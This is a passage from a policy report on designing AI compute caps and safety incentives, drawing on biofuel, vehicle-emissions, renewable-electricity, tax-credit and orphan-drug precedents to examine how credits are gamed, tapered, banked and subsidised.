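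Biofuel mandates often correct mistakes after the fact, which is a poor model for AI. If a supplier hands in fake credits, the government can make it buy real ones, and one batch of oil falsely labelled as used cooking oil does limited damage by itself. If a dangerous model escaped or caused a catastrophe, making the developer buy the missing permits would not undo the harm. Checking months after the fuel has been burned may be good enough for carbon, but an AI regulator would need to carry out the most important checks before a model is released.

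The AI scheme would at least have fewer companies to check than the European biofuel database, which has to follow about 31,000, many of them handling small amounts of waste. Only a few developers can afford to train the largest models, so inspectors could examine each one in detail instead of relying on samples and certificates. Smaller developers claiming the discount would be harder to cover, especially if they built on models that anyone can download.

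## Deciding how long credits last: evidence from car and electricity rules

The European Commission twice tried to abolish most of the multipliers for biofuels, and legislators kept them both times. By then producers had invested expecting the advantage to last. Rules for cars and electricity offer better evidence on when an advantage should shrink or end, because many set a date for that at the start.

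### What early bonuses did to American car emissions

US federal rules limit the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, so a manufacturer that sells an electric car can also sell higher-emitting petrol cars and still meet the limit. *Unintended Consequences*, by Michalek, Jenn and Azevedo, points out that this happens even if the electric car counts only once. The federal rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, adds bonuses by counting electric driving as zero grams of carbon dioxide per mile and, in certain model years, counting one electric car as several.

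By the average-standard arithmetic given earlier, each electric car that replaces a petrol car changes the fleet's permitted lifetime emissions by

extra emissions = (m − 1) × L × lifetime miles

where m is the number of cars it counts as and L is the limit per mile. If it counts as two, the limit is 200 grams and cars last 200,000 miles, the extra is 40 tonnes. The owner burns no petrol, but the manufacturer's other customers burn more than he saves.

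*Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2016) derived a fuller formula and applied it to government sales projections for 2012 to 2025. Each alternative-fuel vehicle sold in place of a conventional one raised fleet emissions by between 0 and 60 tonnes and petrol use by up to 7,000 gallons, depending on the type and year. In total, the incentives added 30 to 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3 to 8 billion gallons of petrol over the vehicles' lifetimes. The true effect could be 30 to 40 percent larger, because cars are less efficient on the road than in laboratory tests.

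These estimates assume that manufacturers use all the slack they get, but one comfortably within its limit would not need to. In *Federal Policy Reverses Benefits of Alternative Fuel Vehicles*, Moore (2016) puts the peak of the effect for electric cars in 2017, when the bonus was largest.

The 2012 rule's formula for these credits contained an error. EPA's *Light-Duty Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Program Technical Amendments* (2020) corrected the error three years after the first 2017 models qualified for the credits.

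### Credit for fuel that drivers didn't buy

The largest share of the damage that Jenn and colleagues calculated came from flexible-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85 percent ethanol. Federal fuel-economy law assumed that drivers would use E85 half the time and counted each gallon of it as 0.15 gallons. A car that did 25 miles per gallon on petrol and 15 on E85 therefore got an official rating of 40. In practice, drivers rarely used E85, because few stations sold it and a tank of it didn't take them as far as a tank of petrol. Manufacturers still earned the credit, and making a car able to run on E85 cost them little.

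Under the law, flexible-fuel credits could raise a manufacturer's fleet average by at most 1.2 miles per gallon. From 2015 that limit fell by 0.2 miles per gallon a year until it reached zero in 2020. Congress had published the schedule in 2007, so manufacturers had years of notice. But the credit was originally due to end in 2004, and regulators and Congress had extended it repeatedly before they agreed on the phase-out. A similar credit under the greenhouse-gas rules expired in 2016.

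### Europe's super-credits

The European Union's version of the bonus is called a super-credit. A car that emitted less than 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre counted as more than one car in its manufacturer's average.

| Year | Cars that each low-emission car counted as |
|---|---|
| 2012 and 2013 | 3.5 |
| 2014 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 1.5 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 1.67 |
| 2022 | 1.33 |
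| From 2023 | 1 |

The bonus came back in 2020 along with a tighter emissions limit, but this time the law capped it. Super-credits could lower a manufacturer's calculated average by at most 7.5 grams per kilometre in total across 2020 to 2022, so a manufacturer that used 5 grams in 2020 had 2.5 left for the next two years. The cap directly limited how much the credits could weaken the emissions limit, however many electric cars people bought. Because each manufacturer had its own cap, none had to rush to claim credits before its rivals did.

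In December 2025 the Commission proposed a third round, as part of a revision that López Hernández (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, describes as adding flexibility to the car rules. According to Akin Gump's *Steering Toward 2035*, each electric car up to 4.2 metres long and assembled in Europe would count as 1.3 cars until 2034. The multiplier is lower than before but has no yearly taper. Motor1's *The EU's New Small Electric Car Category Comes With 'Super Credits'* reports that the Commission also wants to freeze the requirements for this class of car for ten years so manufacturers can plan.

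The research group ICCT thinks the credits could draw investment into cheap electric cars, which manufacturers have neglected. But it warns that they would also let manufacturers register more combustion cars, and it wants a cap on the credits. According to Transport & Environment, the industry has instead asked for a broader scope. The proposal was still before Parliament in May 2026, when its environment committee received Salini (2026), *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*.

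### California's credits and Tesla's battery swaps

California has required large manufacturers to earn credits from zero-emission cars in proportion to their total sales. For model years 2018 to 2025, DieselNet's *Light-Duty ZEV Emission Standard* gives the formula for an electric car as

credits = 0.01 × range in miles + 0.5

up to a maximum of 4. The state wanted longer ranges, and it got them sooner than it expected. The requirement for 2025 was 22 percent. A manufacturer whose electric cars went 150 miles would earn 2 credits for each and need them to make up 11 percent of its sales. At 350 miles it would need only 5.5 percent.

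The state once expected electric cars to make up about 15 percent of sales in 2025. By early 2017 it had lowered that estimate to under 8 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, partly because of the cars' longer ranges and partly because manufacturers had saved so many old credits. Credits based on AI safety scores could become easier to earn in the same way, since many of these scores rise as models become more capable.

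Before 2018 the state also gave extra credit for fast refuelling. California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Amendment to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation Fast Refueling Credit Provision* (2015) explains that a car with a range of 300 miles earned 4 credits, or 9 if it could regain nearly all of that range within 15 minutes. Hydrogen cars could do this at a pump. Tesla designed its Model S so that a machine could replace the battery, which let the company earn the maximum, as Green Car Reports' *Why Tesla Launched Battery Swapping* noted. Tesla had no petrol cars to offset, so it could sell its credits to other manufacturers.

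In 2013 the California Air Resources Board's staff proposed to stop counting battery swaps. Tesla objected and offered to report each year on how much customers used them. According to the Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, it kept the bonus but required evidence of real use. Its staff then suggested making the bonus proportional to the share of miles customers drove on swapped batteries. Tesla argued in its *Comments to Proposed Amendments to Section 1962.1* (2014) that this gave too little incentive to build a network of swap stations, and the Board settled on a credit for each documented swap. A manufacturer could claim up to 25 swaps from one car, but its total claims could not exceed its number of eligible cars.

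As a result, a single Model S that changed its battery 25 times could earn the bonus for 25 cars, or 125 extra credits, worth $437,500 at the Board's estimated price of $3,500 a credit. In March 2015, the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla battery swap at Harris Ranch?* reported that Tesla's swap station, beside a motorway restaurant between Los Angeles and San Francisco, was open to only a small number of owners. Tesla wouldn't say whether it had built the station mainly for the credits.

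The Board proposed to allow only one swap per car, partly, it said, to prevent "gaming". Under deliberately generous assumptions, 600 cars would have earned extra credits worth $262.5 million with 25 swaps each, compared with $10.5 million with one swap each. But the Board had held its first workshop on the subject in May 2013, and the new limit could apply only to 2017 models because cars from the two previous model years were already on the road. The whole bonus was due to end with the 2018 models anyway.

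Carmakers earned credits for flexible-fuel cars and swappable batteries whether or not drivers used the alternative fuel or swapped the batteries. An AI developer might similarly claim credit for a model that can run under a safety monitor, even if most customers switch the monitor off. It would be better to give credit for monitored use, and to limit how much credit a developer can earn from any one customer's use.

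### How old credits weaken new limits

Banking, or saving unused credits for a later year, gives companies a reason to act early and protects them from a sudden shortage. But the savings can grow so large that a new limit has no effect for years. At the end of 2016, ClimateWire (2016) reported that manufacturers held more than 345,000 credits in California, and that by Tesla's count the balance had grown by an average of 46 percent a year since 2012. One analyst estimated that these credits could substitute for about 100,000 cars.

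California's next set of rules raised the requirement to 35 percent for 2026 and gave only about one credit per car. But manufacturers could still use credits saved under the old rules, which reduced the number of new electric cars they had to sell.

The state did limit this. *Advanced Clean Cars II* (Bui, Hall and Searle, 2022) explains that new credits expire after four more model years and manufacturers must use the current year's credits before any saved ones. The rules also divide old credits by 2.1. That wasn't enough for long-range cars, since one that had earned 4 credits would still be worth 1.9, nearly twice as much as a new car. Credits for beating the target in the two years before the rules began were limited more strictly. They could cover at most 15 percent of a year's requirement, and only for the first three years.

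It is unclear how well these limits would have worked. In 2025 the federal government moved to revoke the permission California needs to enforce the new rules, a step the California Air Resources Board calls illegal. The older sales requirements ended with the 2025 models.

Banking would be a bigger problem for AI, because a saved unit of compute can train a more capable model as training methods improve. Suppose developers in the fictional country use 80 of their 100 permits this year and save 20. Training methods then become three times as efficient, so the regulator cuts next year's cap to 33 to keep it equally strict. With the saved permits, developers can use 53. To cancel the effect of better methods, the regulator would also have to divide the 20 saved permits by three, which leaves about 7 and a total of 40. Banking also lets one developer save permits for several years and use them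 all on a single enormous model, so a country that allows banking needs a separate limit on the size of each model.

### British bands and American solar shares

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, required electricity suppliers to hand in certificates for renewable power. At first, every megawatt-hour earned one certificate. Oxera's *Reform of the Renewables Obligation* describes two faults in the scheme. Cheap methods, such as burning some biomass in a coal plant, could get more support than they needed. The certificate price could also collapse if renewable output exceeded the total suppliers had to buy.

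From April 2009 the government sorted technologies into bands that earned different numbers of certificates, in effect giving each band its own multiplier. It also set the obligation above the expected supply of certificates to prevent a surplus. According to Pöyry's *Potential impact of revised Renewables Obligation technology bands* (2011), the government promised to review the bands every four years, taking account of each technology's costs and the bill for consumers. A special review in 2009, ahead of that schedule, settled on two certificates for offshore wind, falling to 1.5 from April 2014. Ministers later replaced that cut with smaller ones, to 1.9 and then 1.8.

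American states used similar rules, and most let wind, usually the cheapest option, supply nearly all the renewable electricity. *Supporting Solar Power in Renewables Portfolio Standards* (Wiser, Barbose and Holt, 2010) compared two ways to help solar power. Fourteen states reserved a share for it, and five gave it extra credit through a multiplier.

| Device | What it brought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
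| British bands, with fixed tariffs for small producers | About 75 terawatt-hours in 2015–16, from all renewable sources | £5 billion that year, or about £67 per megawatt-hour |
| American reserved shares for solar and small-scale power | More than 250 megawatts of solar panels from 2000 to 2009 | 0.01 to 0.04 percent of electricity costs in five states, about 1 percent in New Jersey and Arizona |
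| American solar multipliers | No significant increase in solar output | A lower real share of renewable power |

The British numbers come from the National Audit Office's *Low-carbon electricity supported by the Levy Control Framework* (2016). Britain's scheme clearly brought more power and cost much more, but the comparison is uneven. The British scheme covered a whole country and every major renewable technology, while the American shares were tiny and began when solar panels were still expensive. The 250 megawatts would produce only about a third of a terawatt-hour a year.

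A multiplier worked in Britain, where developers could expect the certificate price to hold up and a power station normally kept the band it started with. It did little for American solar, because a solar company with a multiplier still had to win a contract against large wind farms and had no guarantee of a buyer. A reserved share gave solar companies a market, but the nine states with active shares in 2008 met only 68 percent of them, and just three states met theirs in full. Wiser and colleagues also warn that a multiplier can overpay if the government doesn't lower it as costs fall.

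Lowering an advantage can backfire too. Oxera's *Impact of changes to onshore wind banding* estimated that cutting onshore wind from 1 certificate to 0.9 could raise costs by £70 million to £84 million a year by 2020, because more expensive offshore wind would replace the lost projects. It estimated that a cut to 0.75 would add more than £200 million. For AI, this suggests checking what developers would build instead before lowering the advantage of a cheap, fairly safe kind of system.

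Britain also capped the total cost of three schemes, but the cap worked badly. The limit for 2020–21 was £7.6 billion, but the National Audit Office's *Controlling the consumer-funded costs of energy policies* put the forecast at £8.7 billion. Utility Week reports that the government responded by closing the Renewables Obligation early and cutting tariffs for small producers. An automatic taper linked to spending would have slowed the growth in costs sooner and given investors more warning.

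### When early generosity pays

The argument for starting with generous credits is that manufacturers have to build expensive early versions before they can learn to build cheaper ones. Unit costs also fall as factories grow, and investors want to know what they will earn before they commit. Michalek, one of the researchers who found that the American bonuses raised emissions, still thinks encouraging electric cars early might be worthwhile if it speeds up a lasting move away from petrol. But he and his colleagues add that such policies deserve credit for future benefits only if the change would otherwise have happened more slowly or not at all.

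The fictional country faces the same trade-off. Suppose a safer unit carries half the risk of an ordinary one, so a weight of 0.5 is fair. To help the safer class get started, the regulator lowers the weight to 0.3. Each safer unit now adds 0.2 units of risk overall, so 60 of them add 12 in a year. If the experience helps developers cut the relative risk to 0.4, and the weight then returns to 0.5, each safer unit removes 0.1 units of risk. At 60 safer units a year, it takes two years to make up for one year of the bonus. Wind farms last much longer than that, but the AI systems that developers learned from may be obsolete by then.

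Giving investors certainty is also expensive. In 2014 Britain awarded eight early contracts, mostly for offshore wind, to reassure investors while it prepared a new support scheme. The National Audit Office's *Early contracts for renewable electricity* (2014) put their lifetime cost to consumers at £16.6 billion and found that they gave investors certainty at least five months sooner. Most of that money paid for electricity rather than for the earlier certainty, but the government committed it before it could see what later projects would cost.

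Companies also defend an advantage once they have it. Besides Tesla's letters, the Californian record includes objections from BMW and Toyota to a cap on credits from sources other than pure zero-emission cars. Both said they needed the flexibility. They may have been right about their own costs, but a regulator who hears mostly from companies that hold credits will tend to keep those credits valuable.

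### A schedule for AI

A designer can settle most of this before issuing the first credit, while no company yet has credits to protect.

1. Set a ceiling on the total bonus. The fictional country could let the start-up bonus save developers at most 12 permits over two years. Like Europe's ceiling of 7.5 grams, this limits the dilution directly. Each developer should have its own part of the total.
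2. Publish a taper that ends at the fair weight. With a relative risk of one half, the weight could rise from 0.3 to 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and finally 0.5 in half-year steps. If developers used 30 safer units in each half-year, the bonus would save them 6 permits, then 4.5, then 3, and they would reach the ceiling of 12 during the third period.
3. Give every banked credit an expiry date and reduce its value in the meantime.
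4. Name the events that trigger an early review. These could include developers using half of the bonus ceiling ahead of schedule, or somebody converting a certified system into a dangerous one.

The right interval depends on how fast training methods improve. In the estimate by Ho and colleagues given earlier, the compute needed for a given result halves about every 8 months. Over the four years between British reviews, a unit of compute would become 64 times as powerful. Over the ten years of Europe's proposed freeze for small cars, it would become more than 30,000 times as powerful. If the regulator can tolerate a drift of some fraction d before it adjusts the rules, then

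months between adjustments = halving time × log₂(1 + d)

A drift of 30 percent and a halving time of 8 months give a period of 3 months. Ho's plausible range of halving times, 5 to 14 months, gives about 2 to 5 months. At the central halving time of 8 months, a banked permit should lose about 8 percent of its value each month. After a year it would retain a little over a third of its value and could then expire.

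No agency can hold hearings and rewrite its definitions every three months. California took about two years to propose a fix for one battery-swap rule. The quarterly changes would therefore have to follow a published formula based on an independent estimate of how fast methods are improving. A full review of what counts as safer could happen once a year, or sooner after a trigger.

Developers would still need to know their costs before they start training. They could keep the weight that applied when they got their permits for perhaps a year, much as a British power station kept its band, but this protection shouldn't apply if new evidence shows that a system is dangerous. With permits at $50 million each, a change in weight of 0.05 is worth $25 million on a 10-unit model. If the weight depended on the release date, developers could save that much by cutting safety testing short and releasing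 before the next step. Fixing the weight on the day they apply for permits removes that incentive, although some will then apply for models they haven't finished designing.

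## Adding subsidies for safer systems

A counting weight rewards developers with permits, but a government can also give them money. The main economic argument for doing both comes from climate policy. Taxing or limiting a harmful technology reduces its harm now, while supporting research changes what people will know how to build later.

### Why a cap may need research support

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can produce goods with clean or dirty technology. In the model, scientists work on whichever technology they expect to earn more from, and each invention builds on earlier ones in the same field. Economists call this directed technical change because prices and policies influence which technologies scientists improve.

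The dirty technology starts ahead. It has the larger market, so scientists earn more by improving it, and that puts it further ahead. If the two fields are equally easy to work in, then

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research ≈ (clean productivity / dirty productivity)^(2(ε − 1)/3)

where ε is the elasticity of substitution, or roughly how many percent buyers change their mix of the two when the relative price changes by 1 percent. The formula uses the paper's assumption that labour accounts for two thirds of production.

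Suppose ε is 3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one. Clean research then earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so the government would have to raise clean profits by roughly 150 percent to attract scientists. If those scientists improved the clean technology by 2 percent a year, it would catch up in about 35 years. The subsidy could then end, because scientists would stay without it.

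The best policy in this model combines a tax on dirty production with a subsidy for clean research. The tax deals with the damage from today's production. The subsidy is needed because inventors don't consider how much their work will help later inventors. A tax alone can also redirect research, but the government has to set it higher than today's damage justifies. In one calculation, it had to start 40 times higher than the tax in the combined policy, which was very small.

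In a tiered cap, the permit price acts as the tax. By the same reasoning, a cap strict enough to make developers invent new kinds of safer systems might be much stricter than present dangers require. Research support would let the regulator set a looser cap.

Whether temporary research support can prevent a disaster depends on how easily the clean technology can replace the dirty one, which is measured by ε. With the paper's numbers, temporary support can work only if ε is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the two technologies are complements, which people use together, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

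A narrow AI tool that does a general agent's job is a substitute for the agent. A program that monitors the agent is closer to a complement, since customers who buy more agents will also want more monitoring. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered research that only makes existing machines less polluting. In that case, the subsidy had to be permanent, and it slowed growth. Much AI safety research likewise makes a dangerous system less dangerous without replacing it.

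The model also assumes that knowledge mostly stays in its own field. Better oil drilling does little for solar panels, but a better way to train narrow AI systems may work just as well for general ones. The results still hold if fields share some knowledge, but narrow and general AI may share too much, in which case a subsidy for the safer class would also improve the systems it was supposed to replace.

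If the argument applies, the subsidy should start early, because the gap between the technologies grows with delay. In the climate example, waiting ten years was equivalent to losing between 0.04 and 8.5 percent of consumption, depending on how easily clean energy replaces fossil fuel and how much weight people give to the future.

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that prices redirect research. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* examines car industry patents across 80 countries and finds that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with a history of dirty patents also tended to keep patenting dirty technology. These findings do not support the claim that a subsidy can safely end.

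### When expensive compute makes AI safer

A cap makes compute more expensive, and developers need compute for safety work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined what happens when developers in a race have to pay more for it. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance and Xp is the compute used to improve it. Xs is the compute used for safety, and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how much extra compute helps. The parameter θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves.

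If a developer uses less compute for both purposes, its system is weaker and therefore easier to make safe (when θ is positive), but the developer also does less safety work. Suppose it halves both amounts. Putting the first equation into the second shows that s changes by a factor of

(1/2)^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 10 percent chance of disaster. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25, s rises by about 19 percent, and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5 percent. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, s falls by about 16 percent, and the chance of disaster rises to 11.7 percent.

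Less compute therefore improves safety only if θβ > α, or equivalently θ > α/β. This calculation holds the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical developers chose the split themselves.

Nobody has measured θ for current AI systems, so it isn't clear which case applies. If θ is low, a tight cap could make each developer less careful even while it reduces total risky compute. A lower price for safety compute alone might prevent this. But the model has one price for both uses, and in practice the same chips work for either, so a developer could claim the lower price and then use the chips to improve performance.

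### Subsidising one developer

A government might instead subsidize only the developer it trusts most. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use the subsidized compute for safety rather than performance. In practice, this would create a monopoly. The result also assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it valued more powerful AI for its own sake, it might use the subsidy to build that instead.

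Smaller subsidies can do harm, even when they go to a more careful developer. Suppose a government halves the price of compute for a developer that is slightly more careful than its only rival. The rival falls behind and cuts safety work to catch up. The careful developer may not be able to do enough extra safety work to compensate.

Jensen and colleagues tested this with two definitions of "careful". Under the first, the careful developer knows how hard safety is and its rival thinks it is easier. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the rival is extremely overconfident, subsidising the careful developer is safer. If the rival is only a little overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer. When every developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, the careful developer may not be the better one to subsidise, even if its rival is extremely overconfident.

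Under the second definition, the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Subsidising the less careful developer is then safer for many values of the other parameters. That developer was cutting back on safety because of competition, so being ahead relieves the pressure, while the careful developer compromises less on safety when it falls behind.

Subsidising the more productive developer works better when θ is fairly high, because it widens that developer's lead and lets it slow down. At still higher values of θ, the example in the paper is safest with no subsidy. A government would therefore need to know θ, the developers' attitudes and the source of the danger before choosing whom to subsidise. A minimum safety standard for every developer would be a sensible first step, since it would limit how far a rival could cut safety in response.

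### Penalties and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared penalties with rewards in a different model of a race. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster. Other teams imitate those that do best.

In the model, if careless teams move twice as fast, the outcome depends on the chance that their carelessness ends in disaster. Above about 83 percent, teams learn to be careful without any intervention. Below 50 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk. Between those numbers, everyone would be better off with precautions, but careless teams still win and others copy them.

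Penalties can help in that middle range. Outside it, they can slow work that is worthwhile in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards sped up careful teams and, in several scenarios, led to safe choices without over-regulation.

The 50 percent threshold would be far too high for a real catastrophe. It is that high because, in the model, a disaster makes the careless team lose its winnings but does not harm the public. If the model included harm to the public, fewer penalties would count as over-regulation.

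The penalties and rewards also come from other teams rather than from a government. A careful team might report a competitor's misconduct or share knowledge with another careful team, which slows it down somewhat. Unlike a tax office, each team can see what the other did in the previous round, so it never rewards a team that only pretended to be careful.

This study and the one by Jensen and colleagues both use models rather than observations of AI companies. Jensen and colleagues solved theirs by computer for many sample values but did not prove the general claims. Their model also has a fixed number of developers, although a subsidy might attract new ones. Both models can help identify ways a subsidy could fail, but they can't establish how often it would.

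### Tax credits proposed for AI safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. In March 2025, Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* reported that the group would ask Republicans to include the credit in a large budget bill. To qualify under the group's memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a publicly available policy for managing risk as its models become more capable. The credit would expire after ten years.

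The research can fall into any of eight areas, including alignment, protection against attacks, privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. Some are very broad. For example, a company that studies how office workers use its chatbot could probably call the work human-AI collaboration, even though it would do it anyway to sell more subscriptions.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with a fictional company that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income on which the company pays no tax. At the American corporate rate of 21 percent, this would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the research cost. An ordinary tax credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million, or 25 percent of the cost. Companies that make a loss owe no tax on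 profits, so Haykel suggests letting them receive the credit as cash or transfer it to others.

The rule about the previous year is meant to ensure additionality, meaning that the government pays for research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. But the example seems to apply the credit to all qualifying research, not only to the increase. If so, the credit has a notch like those in the Gas Guzzler Tax, and a company that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would get $10 million for $1 million of extra research.

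Companies could also exploit the rule by changing when they spend. A company that spent $40 million every year would get nothing, because its spending would never exceed the previous year's. If it alternated between $39 million and $41 million, it would spend the same amount on research over two years and collect $10.25 million. Paying only for the increase would shrink this reward, but a company could still collect more by making larger swings in its spending. A baseline averaged over several earlier years would be harder to exploit.

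The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a broader scheme, with a credit for safety research, incentives for people who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. An earlier draft of the article also included tax surcharges for preventable risks, according to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki.

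The credit for buyers would work like tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel (2026) suggests in *Catalytic Regulation* that a business using a certified service could get back, say, 10 percent of its AI bill. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, because they would want to sell to American customers. The government could update the certification requirements once or twice a year.

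A credit for buyers could cost far more than one for research. Suppose businesses spend $50 billion a year on AI, and a 10 percent credit raises the share spent on certified services from 70 to 80 percent. The government would pay $4 billion, 10 percent of $40 billion, to change $5 billion of purchases. If every major service qualified, it would pay $5 billion a year and change nobody's choice of service. The lower price would also encourage customers to use more AI, which might raise total risk if there were no cap.

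Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see it as an advantage that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This makes the incentives easier to pass in a Congress worried about competition with China. It also makes them a poor substitute for a cap, because a company can claim the tax credit and still train as many dangerous systems as before.

### Whether companies would abuse the credits

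Arbel accepts that officials may struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, but doubts that companies would exploit this. He argues that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to redirect "modest safety subsidies" into that work would make no economic sense and could damage their reputations.

This is a reasonable argument against one kind of abuse, but a company can also collect the credit without redirecting any money, by describing some of the research it had already planned as safety work. This requires little more than a change in accounting, and many real projects improve both safety and capability.

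A Chinese tax policy provides evidence of how companies behave in this position. The government gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending reached a set share of their sales. The economist Daniel Yi Xu, who studied the policy, told Impactful Research (2021) that manufacturers' research spending was concentrated at 3, 4 and 5 percent of sales, the thresholds for large, medium and small companies.

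Suppose a large manufacturer has sales of 1 billion yuan and spends 25 million on research. It must spend 30 million to qualify for a tax cut worth 10 million. Spending another 5 million would be worthwhile even if the research were useless. But the company would gain more by relabeling 5 million yuan of existing office expenses as research.

When China cut corporate income tax for companies that invested in R&D, companies did more research but also relabelled other spending as research. Using tax records, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found a significant increase in reported research and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. An earlier summary of the same title (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) says that some of the relabelled spending was administrative.

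The policy still produced real research. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling research would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent, and concluded that the programme was worthwhile if other companies gained even modestly from the knowledge. They also found that thresholds work better than ordinary tax credits when relabelling is common. This is probably because a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to reach the threshold, whereas an ordinary credit pays for every relabelled yuan. Notches may therefore be useful in a research subsidy, even though they cause problems in a compute cap.

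We can't use the Chinese figure to predict how much AI companies would relabel, because the Chinese tax cut was large and Arbel has a modest credit in mind. A tax office could also examine a few AI developers more closely than thousands of manufacturers, and requiring companies to publish the research would expose the crudest relabelling. But the evidence counts against the idea that relabelling would be irrational. If a credit is large enough to change a company's research plans, it is probably also large enough to change how the company labels its research.

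Relabelling and poor additionality together can make a cheap-looking credit expensive:

cost per extra dollar of research = credit rate / share of claimed spending that is real and additional

Suppose a company claims a 25 percent subsidy on $40 million of safety research, so the government pays it $10 million. About $10 million of the $40 million is other work relabelled as safety research, and the company would have spent another $24 million on safety anyway. Only $6 million, or 15 percent of the claim, is new safety research, so each extra dollar of research costs the government about $1.67. If a university would do the same research with a grant, the grant would be cheaper.

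### The orphan drug precedent

Arbel's main precedent is the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave tax credits for developing drugs for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, as the largest AI companies do, but the credit changed which projects they chose.

This example is encouraging, but the tax credit wasn't the only cause. The Act also gives the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years in which regulators won't approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. That protection can be worth more than the tax saving. Companies would have developed some of the drugs anyway as biology advanced.

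Critics say that companies divide common diseases into small groups of patients to qualify for orphan status, which they call salami slicing. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A cancer with 500,000 patients is too common, but a company might seek orphan status for a drug aimed at the 100,000 whose tumours have a particular mutation. This is sometimes medically justified, because the drug may work only for those patients. It becomes a problem if the company collects the benefits for treating a narrow group and then sells the drug much more widely.

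American rules try to prevent this by requiring that some property of the drug make it unsuitable for the other patients. An AI regulator could use a similar test if a developer presented one general model as twenty narrow products, each with its own name and instructions. The regulator should check whether each product is unable to do the other nineteen jobs or is merely instructed not to.

Success is also easier to judge in drug research. A company has to show in trials that its drug works before regulators will approve it, while AI safety has no equally clear test. Narotzki explains that Eyal and Arbel would begin with broad kinds of spending that officials can verify and refine the list later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They also acknowledge that tax authorities may lack the expertise to assess the claims.

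### Compute grants, procurement and prizes

Governments already subsidise compute, though not for safety. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year in computing subsidies for companies working on large AI models, and that several other Chinese cities have similar programmes. In the paper's model, such subsidies benefit consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation are already low. The model measures value to consumers and doesn't consider safety.

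A grant of compute for safety research may not increase the amount of that research if it goes to a large developer. A company that had planned to use one unit of its own compute on safety can use the grant instead and train a more powerful model with the unit it saved. Inspecting the granted chips would not reveal this, because the company would be using them for safety research as promised. A university with no large cluster has no such compute to divert, so a grant there is more likely to support additional work.

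Governments can use their own purchases to reward safer AI systems. Arbel proposes that companies with strong safety records get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the American government used its purchasing power to encourage companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A government could similarly promise to buy AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, which developers may be reluctant to build without a committed buyer. It would pay only if a developer delivered one. But a developer could sell a safer version to the government and a riskier one to everyone else, so the contract would have to cover both versions.

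Prizes can offer money or only prestige. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year, modelled on the Baldrige Award for quality in American business. The Baldrige Award carries no cash, yet an analysis commissioned by a government agency estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. He also mentions a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. This is weak evidence, because safer workplaces are more likely to join such a programme.

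Arbel argues that companies can't reliably fake the achievements needed to win such honours or top a public safety leaderboard. That may be true of a major discovery that other researchers can check. A leaderboard is more vulnerable to safetywashing, since a company could top it simply by building a more capable model.

| Support | Cost to the government | Additionality | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
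| Tax credit for research | Grows with the amount companies claim | Poor without a good baseline | Easy, through relabelling |
| Tax credit for buyers | Grows with sales, and could reach billions | Poor if most services already qualify | Depends on the certificate |
| Compute grant | Fixed in advance | Good for universities, poor for companies with many chips | Easy for large developers, harder for others |
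| Procurement | Low if the government needed the system anyway | Good if the contract demands more than companies already offer | Moderate, since the buyer can test the product |
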